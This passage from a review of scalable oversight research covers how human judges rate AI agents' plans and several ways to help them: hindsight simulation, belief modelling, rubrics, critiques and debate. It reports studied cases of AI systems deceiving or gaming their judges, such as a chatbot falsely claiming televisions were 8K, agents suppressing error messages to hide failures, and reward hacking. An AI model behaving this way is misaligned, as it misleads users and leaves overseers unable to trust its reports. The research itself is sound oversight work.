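| MONA with the best learned judge | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the figures in the first two rows from result files that the original researchers had released. He also reran a simpler version of their experiment, but the figures in those rows only confirm what is in the files and don't show that new training runs would produce the same result.

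The third row comes from Heath's own training. The agent did not cheat, but it also failed to do the task in about 88% of cases. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little opportunity to get two in while the camera is blocked. Heath points out that the learned judge may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from it. He trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera.

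The learned judge also had an advantage that a real one might lack, because one of its classifiers learned from examples of cheating that someone had already identified. MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when the judge can't identify cheating, which Heath's experiment doesn't test. Heath is an independent researcher and the only author, and he used AI tools for some of the programming and to run some of the experiments.

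### The case for hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on judges' forecasts can corrupt those forecasts. A customer who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation is rating the results she expects. The chatbot can earn a higher rating by raising her expectations, even if the advice is bad, which she finds out only later. They propose showing judges the consequences before they rate the advice. A model simulates these consequences, because letting people suffer real ones would be slow and sometimes unethical.

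The researchers tested this mainly with a shopping chatbot. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 gave a utility of 0.8.

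During training, a larger language model played the customer and decided what to buy. It then simulated the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television was not 8K, and chose the better of two shopping experiences. For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot on choices made before the outcome was known. They also tried a smaller, less accurate model as the simulator.

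| When the judge chose | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome from the smaller simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot in the first row satisfied its simulated customers almost completely but usually led them to buy the wrong thing. For example, it claimed that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that none met the 8K requirement.

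The last row suggests that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If designers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, the simulator may still be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot can't increase the error by praising them.

Liang and colleagues also calculated how far the simulation has to look ahead. If judges see *N* steps of consequences, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

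$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. It assumes that the simulated consequences are correct.

The researchers then had 200 people try two chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

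| Result | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants at first rated both chatbots almost the same, even though one served them much worse. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss bad advice, but weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because the training labels came from a language model and the participants only tested the finished chatbots. The outcome was also a single fact that participants learned within minutes. If a database move exposes customer records, the company may not find out for a year, and even then the judge may see only part of the result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with many stages would need a more adaptable simulation.

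Farquhar and colleagues reply that the chatbot's flattery is a single-step reward hack, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They expect hindsight to encourage multi-step hacks instead, and cite the frozen model in the loan task as an example. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep to forecasts and address flaws within a step by other methods, such as AI help for judges.

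The two sets of results are compatible because the shopping chatbot can describe a television but can't change it. Once the customer has decided, the outcome depends on facts beyond the chatbot's control. An agent that moves a database, by contrast, can change the server, the logs and the checks the company uses to learn how the move went.

Simulation doesn't solve this as easily for plans. A simulator needs Plan B as input to predict how it will go, so designers can't keep the agent's work out of the simulation as they can with a sales conversation. If the agent describes a risky step as routine, the simulator may underestimate the risk, just as a judge might. Hindsight is therefore most useful where the agent has little control over the evidence, for example when an outside auditor chooses what to inspect.

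A company can also use outcomes to improve its judges without using those outcomes as labels. If an audit finds that a move exposed customer records, the judge can learn which setting caused it and look for that setting in later plans. She then marks a plan down for a reason she understands. But if the company automatically adjusted its scores to favour the kinds of plans that had ended well, it would again be training on outcomes, only after a delay. A plan that left out the database comparison would look as successful as before, and the agent would learn to propose it.

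## What judges miss when their picture of the world is incomplete

A judge bases her label for Plan B on her picture of the plan, whether she forecasts how it will go or looks at the result afterwards. That picture can be incomplete in four ways.

| What she lacks | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact she can't observe | The old server has a failing disk, which appears only in logs that the agent has read | Access to the logs |
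| A correct belief about cause and effect | She thinks that copying a database also copies the rules about who may open it | Records of how earlier moves ended |
| An outcome she has never thought of | The customer records end up open to the internet | Time to think, or someone who has seen it happen |
| A concept | She doesn't know that computers can store letters under different encodings, so she can't see that one setting will garble names such as "Zoë" | Training, or a colleague who can explain |

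Extra time helps a judge think of outcomes she has overlooked and may let her learn a missing concept, but it doesn't let her inspect a disk she can't access. If she starts with a false belief about access rules, an hour of reasoning may only make her more confident in it.

More data can correct a judge's false belief if the data include results. After reading reports on fifty earlier moves, the judge would notice that the access rules kept disappearing. Reports help less when she lacks a concept, because she could read "wrong encoding" fifty times without understanding what had happened.

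Adding judges helps if they know different things and share what they know. Suppose each judge has a 10% chance of thinking of the exposed records, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten judges thinks of them is 65%. But if only one does, and each judge submits only a rating, the other nine ratings will outweigh hers. If the judges first pool their lists of possible outcomes, all ten can take the exposure into account.

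### Shared and random errors

Averaging the ratings removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. Let *d* be the true difference in value between Plan B and Plan A. Judge *i* estimates it as

$$x_i = d + b + e_i$$

where *b* is an error that all the judges share and *eᵢ* is her own random error, with a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* such estimates has an expected squared error of

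$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More judges shrink the second term and leave the first as it was.

Suppose Plan B exposes the records 3% of the time and none of the judges has thought of this. Plan B is then worth 5.3 and Plan A is worth 9.4, so *d* is −4.1. The judges all overrate Plan B by 6.42, which makes it look 2.32 better than Plan A. Let σ be 10.

| Number of judges | Typical error of their average | Chance that the average favours Plan B |
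|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 59% |
| 25 | 6.7 | 88% |
| 100 | 6.5 | 99% |

As the panel grows, its estimate becomes more accurate, but the panel also becomes more likely to choose the wrong plan. A single judge would have picked Plan A, the right plan, by luck 41% of the time.

Judges on a panel can agree on a plan's value and still be wrong, because they may all lack the same information. To detect this, designers need evidence from outside the panel, such as what happened when the company carried out similar plans.

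### When the agent controls the log

Partial observability is the condition of a judge who sees only part of what the agent did or of the state of the world. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on such a judge's comparisons does to an agent. In their model, she looks at two logs and prefers the one that she believes has the better events behind it:

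$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left[\hat{G}(o_1) - \hat{G}(o_2)\right]}} \qquad \hat{G}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here *o* is what she sees, *s* is a complete course of events that might explain it, and *G*(*s*) is the total reward of those events. *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability she gives to that explanation, and β measures how consistently she picks the option she believes is better. If she sees everything and β is 1, this becomes the formula Christiano and colleagues used for clips.

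The designers train the agent as if the judge had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons the agent learns whatever behaviour looks best to her on average.

In the researchers' example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA as well brings the total to 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and is worth −5, because the judge would dislike the concealment.

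A log that doesn't mention CUDA therefore means either that the agent stopped or that it failed and hid the failure. The table shows two settings from their experiments, which differ in how often the installation succeeds and how suspicious the judge is of such a log.

| Agent's behaviour | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
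|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the honest installation is best, but training selects the one with suppressed errors. The judge values a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, which is still better than the −4 she gives a visible failure. Training would favour concealment unless she was more than 83% sure that a silent log hid a failure.

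In the second setting, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the judge is so suspicious that stopping looks terrible to them. The agent learns to attempt the installation openly, because a visible failure at least shows that it has hidden nothing.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. The trained agent looks better because it makes the judge overestimate its work by more than the best behaviour would. They call the other overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to keep the judge from underestimating its work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

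If the behaviour that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the trained agent provably must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes a judge who is better than a real one, because her choices are consistent with her beliefs apart from random slips.

When a judge evaluates a plan, she reads a description written by the agent instead of a log. Lang and colleagues left this out by assuming that what the judge sees depends only on what happened. An agent that writes its own description has more ways to influence her, such as leaving out a risky step or adding three pages about unnecessary backups.

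### Working back from what the judge believed

If designers knew what a judge believed, they could apply her label to the events she had in mind. For the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, the judges' approval would count in favour of grasping, since that is what they thought they saw.

Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations by giving the training program the judge's exact beliefs. The agent learned the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept suppressing errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's answers reveal only an average value for the two cases. Her answers would be the same if she placed an enormous value on successes with suppressed errors and a very low value on successes without them.

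Designers can't learn a judge's beliefs from her labels alone. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that any set of values fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person turns values into actions. Suppose a judge approves a plan that exposes customer records. She may want the records exposed and have chosen well, want them protected and have chosen as badly as possible, or have no preference and approve such plans by habit.

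Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones, because an explanation with exactly opposite values is about as simple as the right one, and some of the absurd explanations are simpler. Designers therefore have to add an assumption that they can't get from behaviour, for example that nobody at the company wants customer records on the internet. With that assumption, they can treat the approval as a mistake.

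Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, set out what designers would have to know. They assume that people don't imagine complete courses of events, as the earlier model required, and instead think in terms of features, such as "works" or "has a security flaw". Designers would need to know:

- which features the judge cares about
- how strongly each feature is really present in whatever the agent might do
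- how strongly she believes it is present in what she sees
- any limits on what her values could be, if they are to use these

Her rating of an observation *o* is the sum of the believed feature strengths, each multiplied by the value *R* she puts on that feature. The true value of a course of events ξ uses the real strengths:

$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_f \epsilon_f(o)\, R_f \qquad \text{true value}(\xi) = \sum_f \lambda_f(\xi)\, R_f$$

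In one of their examples, a judge rates code without noticing its security flaw. Say she gives it +5 because it works. If she never notices a flaw in any code she rates, her ratings don't depend on how much she dislikes flaws, and a program that infers her values could even conclude that flaws are good. Suppose she rates a second piece of working code, notices its flaw and gives it −15. Since she gives +5 to code that works, her value for the flaw must be −20. Designers who know that the first piece had the same flaw can correct its rating from +5 to −15.

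The judge doesn't have to catch every flaw for this to work, but for each bad feature that can occur, there must be some cases in which she believes it is present. By the same mathematics, a false alarm would be as useful as a real flaw, provided the designers know she believed the flaw was there, because either would show how much she minds it.

The method is therefore most useful when designers know the facts but not how much the judge cares about them. When they are overseeing a capable agent, they may not know the facts either, and Lang and Forré suggest getting both kinds of feature strength from AI models. The internal state of a very capable model would represent what is actually there. The internal state of the same model when told to think like a typical human judge, or of an earlier, less capable version, would represent what the judge believes. Designers would estimate the judge's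 values from her ratings and the second internal state, then apply those values to the first.

Lang and Forré haven't tested this proposal, and they call simulating the judge's beliefs its most speculative part. A model that can imitate what a person says may still base its internal representations on its own information, including the flaw that she missed, rather than on her beliefs. Lang and Forré show that the belief model needn't be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to reproduce any values and ratings that the true one could produce. But if it is too flexible, more sets of values can fit the same ratings.

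### Outcomes that aren't on the list

Analyzing a judge's past ratings won't show how she values something she has never thought of. Economists and decision theorists call this kind of ignorance unawareness and distinguish it from uncertainty.

A judge assigns probabilities only to the outcomes she has thought of. If she hasn't thought of the exposed records, she has given them no probability at all, which is different from giving them a probability of zero. Someone who gave an outcome a probability of zero would bet against it at any odds, and no evidence could change her mind, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. A judge who was merely unaware of the exposure will start to worry as soon as she reads about such a case.

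Economists had to change their models to describe a judge who hasn't thought of a possible outcome. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that in the standard model of knowledge, under a few mild assumptions, a person who is unaware of even one thing can't know anything. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for updating probabilities when a new outcome comes to mind. The person scales down the probabilities of the old outcomes to make room for the new one, keeping their ratios the same. If a judge had given success 98% and data loss 2%, and she gives the new outcome 1%, the old ones become 97.02% and 1.98%.

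The 1% doesn't come from the rule. The proportional adjustment is also right only when the new outcome is separate from the old ones. She had been counting moves that expose the records as successes, so the whole 1% should come out of the 98%.

Reserving the same probability for "something else" under every plan has almost no effect on a judge's choice. Suppose she reserves 1% for both plans and values an unknown outcome at −200. Plan A falls to 7.31 and Plan B to 9.60, so Plan B still ranks first. An equal reserve with an equal utility can never reverse the order of two plans. It can push a plan below zero, the value of leaving the database alone, but here the reserve would have to exceed 4.5% to do that to Plan A.

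To affect the choice, she has to reserve more for the less familiar plan. Reserving about 1.1 percentage points more for Plan B would put Plan A first, so the decision depends on a small number that she has little basis for choosing.

Past data can help judges decide how large the reserve should be. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, which he credited to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the company has records of 200 database moves, and four kinds of failure occurred once each, the chance that the next move will fail in a new way is about 2%.

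This estimate doesn't show how bad the new failure would be. It is also reliable only if the next move is like the earlier ones, so it is a poor guide to an inventive route that nobody has tried. And it counts only failures that somebody noticed, so if an earlier move exposed the records and nobody found out, the company's files list it as a success.

### Research proposals before and after the work

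Research proposals provide some direct evidence of how well people judge plans in advance, because experts routinely rate them before anyone does the work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out proposals for new ways of prompting language models, which other experts had already rated. People had written 19 of the proposals, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

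Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them. The work took 103 hours on average and ended in a short paper. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing whether the idea had come from a person or an AI. The scores run from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
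|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work, experts rated the AI's ideas significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, and their averages ended up below those of the human ideas, though this final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Newer models may write better proposals than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, but the judges in this study were experienced human researchers.

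Within each group, the scores before and after were only weakly related. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Some of the other correlations were negative. These figures probably understate how well the judges did, because each idea was tried only once, and the result also depended on the skill and luck of whoever carried it out. The figures are also imprecise, because the groups had only 19 and 24 ideas.

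The reviewers' comments suggest they went wrong because they often assumed, when rating an idea before the work was done, that it would succeed. One wrote that the result was hard to predict, but that with successful experiments it would make a solid paper. A rating like this measures how good success would be but not how likely it is. Judges who rated the database plans this way would give Plan B 14 and Plan A 10, ignoring the chance of data loss.

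Reviewers who saw the finished work also found problems that the earlier reviews had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and methods that worked only in narrow cases. These reviewers were experienced researchers who presumably knew the concepts well, but they noticed the problems only with an actual experiment in front of them. A careful reader could have caught some flaws by checking facts. For example, one of the AI's proposals called for a dataset that didn't exist.

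Si and colleagues also considered whether the researchers had weakened the AI's ideas while carrying them out. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, nearly all to details of the experiments. In six of the AI's proposals, they used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

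Perhaps the experts would have done better if they had only had to say which of two ideas would work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts pairs of methods from published papers and asked which of the two had won on more of the benchmarks, or standard tests, in the original paper.

Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. Most had published on the topic they were assigned, and each answer took about nine minutes. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than chance. Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as a challenging subset, so the experts might do better on typical ones.

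The experts agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, whereas five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time. The experts therefore seem to have shared some beliefs about what works, but those beliefs didn't help them. One may have been that more mathematically complex methods work better. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more complex method had lost, and people often chose that method.

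The best experts on each topic together scored 60.0%. This doesn't show that some experts could predict the results, because the researchers used the same answers to pick the best experts and to score them. With nine pairs per topic, the average number, the best of five people guessing at random would score about 69%.

The language model GPT-4.1 did better than the experts after the researchers trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and let it search older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Its lead over the experts is uncertain, because chance can easily shift a score on only 45 pairs by 15 percentage points in either direction. Its result on the full set is much more reliable, and before training it had been right only about half the time. The records of past results evidently contained useful information about cause and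 effect, which the model learned to apply to new methods.

Neither study shows that ranking is easier than scoring, because neither had experts do both with the same ideas. As a rough comparison, if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that the higher-rated of two ideas turns out better about 55% of the time, and a correlation of 0.02 means about 51%. The experts who compared pairs were right 49% of the time. The ideas, experts and measures of success differed, but both groups did about as well as chance. Comparing pairs may still make labels more consistent, as it did for the Chinese paintings, without helping judges who don't know how a plan will turn out.

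*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) studies the same task with much smaller models (8 billion parameters). It takes pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and has the models predict which will do better on one particular benchmark, whereas Wen and colleagues counted wins across several. For agents, the equivalent would be predicting which plan suits a particular company's server, rather than which kind of plan usually works.

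A company could train a similar forecaster on its own past database moves, but the forecaster would not learn about exposures that nobody noticed.

### Move 37

Experts can also share a belief that makes them underrate a good plan. In Move 37 against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals knew this kind of move, but they normally played it closer to the edge and thought that playing it on the fifth line gave away too much territory. Polling more of them at that moment would probably have produced more votes against the move.

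AlphaGo assessed how unusual a move was separately from how good it was. One part of the program, trained on human games, put the chance of a person playing Move 37 at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search calculated that the move improved its chances of winning.

A strong program's strange moves can also be bad. Two games after Move 37, Lee Sedol played an unexpected move, and AlphaGo answered it badly. AlphaGo then played several moves that looked odd to the commentators and were in fact bad, and it lost the game. A spectator who had learned from Move 37 to trust the program's odd moves would have misjudged these.

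How a judge should interpret a strange plan depends on how often the agent's plans are sound. Suppose she finds 2% of sound plans and 40% of flawed plans strange.

| Share of the agent's plans that are sound | Strange but sound, per 1,000 plans | Strange and flawed, per 1,000 plans | Chance that a strange plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 120 | 10% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 4 | 71% |

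A judge should treat strangeness as a serious warning when a plan comes from one of the weakest agents. Most strange plans from the strongest agents would not be bad, but she might still reject them all if a single flawed one could do enough damage.

She needs the agent's record on similar tasks to tell which row applies, because a closer look at the plan won't settle it. A trustworthy record is harder to get for database moves than for Go. She could learn more about this plan from a trial on a copy of the database, but if the copy isn't connected to the internet, the trial won't show that the plan exposes the records.

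## Helping judges with rubrics, critiques and AI assistance

A judge who overlooked the exposed records may only need someone to point out the relevant line of the plan. Designers can provide this help in several ways, each of which fills a different gap in her knowledge.

### Splitting a plan into parts

A long plan can overwhelm a judge who would understand any single piece of it. Splitting lets her, or several specialists, deal with one piece at a time:

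1. A person or a model divides the plan into parts.
2. Judges assess each part separately.
3. A person or a program combines the assessments into a label for the whole plan.

Perhaps nobody has ever carried out Plan B, but an experienced engineer may know how often each of its parts goes wrong.

| Part of Plan B | Chance of losing data |
|---|---|
| Copy the records to the new server | 0.5% |
| Convert them to the new format | 1% |
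| Connect the new server to the internet and retire the old one | 0.5% |

The chance that all three parts succeed is 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98%, the figure stipulated for Plan B. The engineer only had to estimate the chance of success for three familiar jobs, instead of guessing it for an unfamiliar route.

Multiplying works only if each estimate describes the part as it will run after the earlier ones:

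$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)$$

Here *S*₁ means that the first part succeeds, and so on. A judge who sees only the third part can estimate how often such a step succeeds in general, but not how often it succeeds after this particular copy and conversion.

Suppose that in 3% of runs the copy leaves out the rules about who may open the records. This does no harm while the new server is disconnected, so the judge of the first part finds no danger. Connecting a server is routine if its access rules are in place, so the judge of the third part also finds no danger. But together the two parts put the customer records on the internet. Although each judge gave a reasonable answer about her own part, a 3% chance of this makes Plan A the better plan, as before.

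Designers can require a list, for each part of a plan, of what it needs from earlier parts and what it provides for later ones. The list for the third part would then include "access rules in place", and someone would have to confirm that the first part provides them. This works if somebody thinks to list the condition. Checking every combination of parts instead soon becomes impractical, since a plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

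Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried splitting up questions that the language model GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. People recruited online supplied answers to subtasks where the model's stated confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search, but fell by 41.7 points on a set of difficult science questions.

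On three sets of questions about deception, splitting the questions into subtasks made no difference. In one kind of case, the model broke a conversation about gardening into subtasks about gardening, so nobody was asked to decide whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The test covered only 122 questions from eight sets, so the figures for individual sets are rough. But the failure on deception has a clear cause, and a judge of plans could have the same problem if a model chooses the subtasks.

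### Scoring against a written list

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a plan. It helps a judge who would recognise a problem but might forget to look for it, and it gives several judges the same standard. Designers write the criteria, the judge marks which ones the plan meets, and a rule turns her marks into a score or a verdict.

For a database move, one criterion could be that someone tries to open the records from outside the company. An engineer who has once seen records exposed can add that criterion, and every later judge will then check for it.

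The scoring rule can undo this advantage. Suppose the score is the share of ten criteria that a plan meets. A plan that fails only the access test, leaving the records open, scores 90%, while a safe plan with two untidy details scores 80%. Designers can reject any plan that fails the access test, or give the test more weight, which again requires judging how bad an exposure is.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives some evidence that AI can help people check court filings against a list, which in this study had seven requirements. Participants with an AI assistant correctly rejected more filings with major defects than participants without one. Recall, the share of the relevant cases that reviewers find, held steady or rose on six of the requirements but fell on the seventh. The requirements, such as a correct address for the debtor, were known in advance, which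 is when a rubric should help most.

### Research plans trained on rubric scores

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a language model to write research plans. They took the rubrics from published papers, whose authors had already found out what the work needed. For machine learning, they used 6,872 papers accepted at two leading conferences:

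1. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, read each paper and wrote up to three research goals. Each came with 15 criteria and a reference solution.
2. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, cut each list to ten criteria and selected the best goal from each paper.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, wrote plans for the goal without seeing the criteria.
4. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans with the criteria and the reference solution in front of it.
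5. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words.

Because the grader had the list of criteria, it only had to check whether a plan contained what the writer had to think of unaided. For example, one goal was to design a system that keeps improving the instructions language models read before using a tool. One criterion required a rule for when the system should stop revising, although the goal contained nothing about stopping.

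The grader also had seven general guidelines, which included being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven. In a test with a smaller model, plans met 29.7% of the criteria after training with both the specific criteria and the guidelines, 20.9% after training without the specific criteria and 19.8% after training without the guidelines. Claude 4 Sonnet graded the plans in that test.

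People took part only in the final evaluation. Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the original and the trained model for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. (The paper's abstract gives this as 70% of goals.) All three experts preferred the trained model's plan in 31 pairs and the original model's plan in two. The trained model's plans scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

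| Question put to the experts | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The last row reflects a weakness in the grader. As training went on, the grader scored the plans higher for economy of effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored them lower. The two graders' overall scores eventually diverged as well, a sign of over-optimisation. Goel and colleagues used a version of the plan-writing model from before that point, but it still wrote plans that experts found needlessly complicated.

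The first limitation Goel and colleagues list is that nobody carried out any of the plans. The 73.4% for better outcomes is therefore a forecast by experts, and Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of research ideas had little relation to how the ideas turned out. Goel and colleagues' study is good evidence that rubrics can be used to train a model to write plans that experts prefer, but we don't yet know whether those plans would also produce better research.

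The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. That is good evidence for the criteria on the lists, but it doesn't show what the lists left out. A paper usually describes a method that worked, so a rubric drawn from it may lack warnings that a failed project would have provided. A company that builds its rubric from successful database moves would have the same problem.

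### Critiques from a second model

A second model can critique a plan by naming specific flaws, each of which the judge checks before giving her label. The critique can supply a fact or a connection that no checklist contains. It is meant for a judge who would not find a flaw herself but can confirm it once she sees it. For example, the critique might point out that part 3 of the plan connects the server, but part 1 doesn't copy the access rules. She might be able to check this in ten minutes, when discovering it herself would have taken a week.

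The procedure depends on her checking the critic's view. If she simply accepts it, she will repeat the critic's mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied how the form of the help affects whether people check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts of this work, and a tenth worked without help. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure and unaided people did better than it did.

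| What participants saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

The verdict and reasoning helped judges most when they were right and harmed them most when they were wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. For a database plan, the equivalent would be a critic that shows the judge the two conflicting lines and lets her draw the conclusion.

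Even this advantage disappeared with more practice. Unaided participants' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Quotations then no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the fullest version, which included the AI's verdict and stated confidence, made people perform significantly worse. Designers who test an aid on new judges therefore have to test it again once those judges have experience.

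Explanations can also make judges more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions on their own, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

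Xu and colleagues showed people two answers, each with a short explanation, on questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, where an overseer needs to catch the error, they improved by only 5.3 points, which could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

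If a judge can't assess a critique, designers can ask for a critique of the critique. To explain its results, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that each further level likely moves people's attention from details to general principles and turns the task into a comparison, which people often find easier than an absolute judgment. The move away from details could be a drawback for the exposed records, because the danger is one missing set of rules. If neither critique mentions those rules, comparing the critiques won't reveal the problem.

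### Two models on opposite sides

A single critic may miss a flaw or argue for the wrong conclusion, with no one to contradict it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and reply to each other over several rounds before the judge decides. One could argue that Plan B should run and the other that it should not. The opponent would be more likely to win if it pointed out the missing access rules, and the defender if it showed that an objection was false. The judge still has to tell real objections from invented ones, but she doesn't have to find the flaw herself.

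In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. About half the participants in each experiment started with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the arguments and chose again.

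In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In another experiment, a single copy argued for an assigned statement, which could be true or false, and the participant could question the model.

| Result | Debate (92 people) | One adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
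| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |

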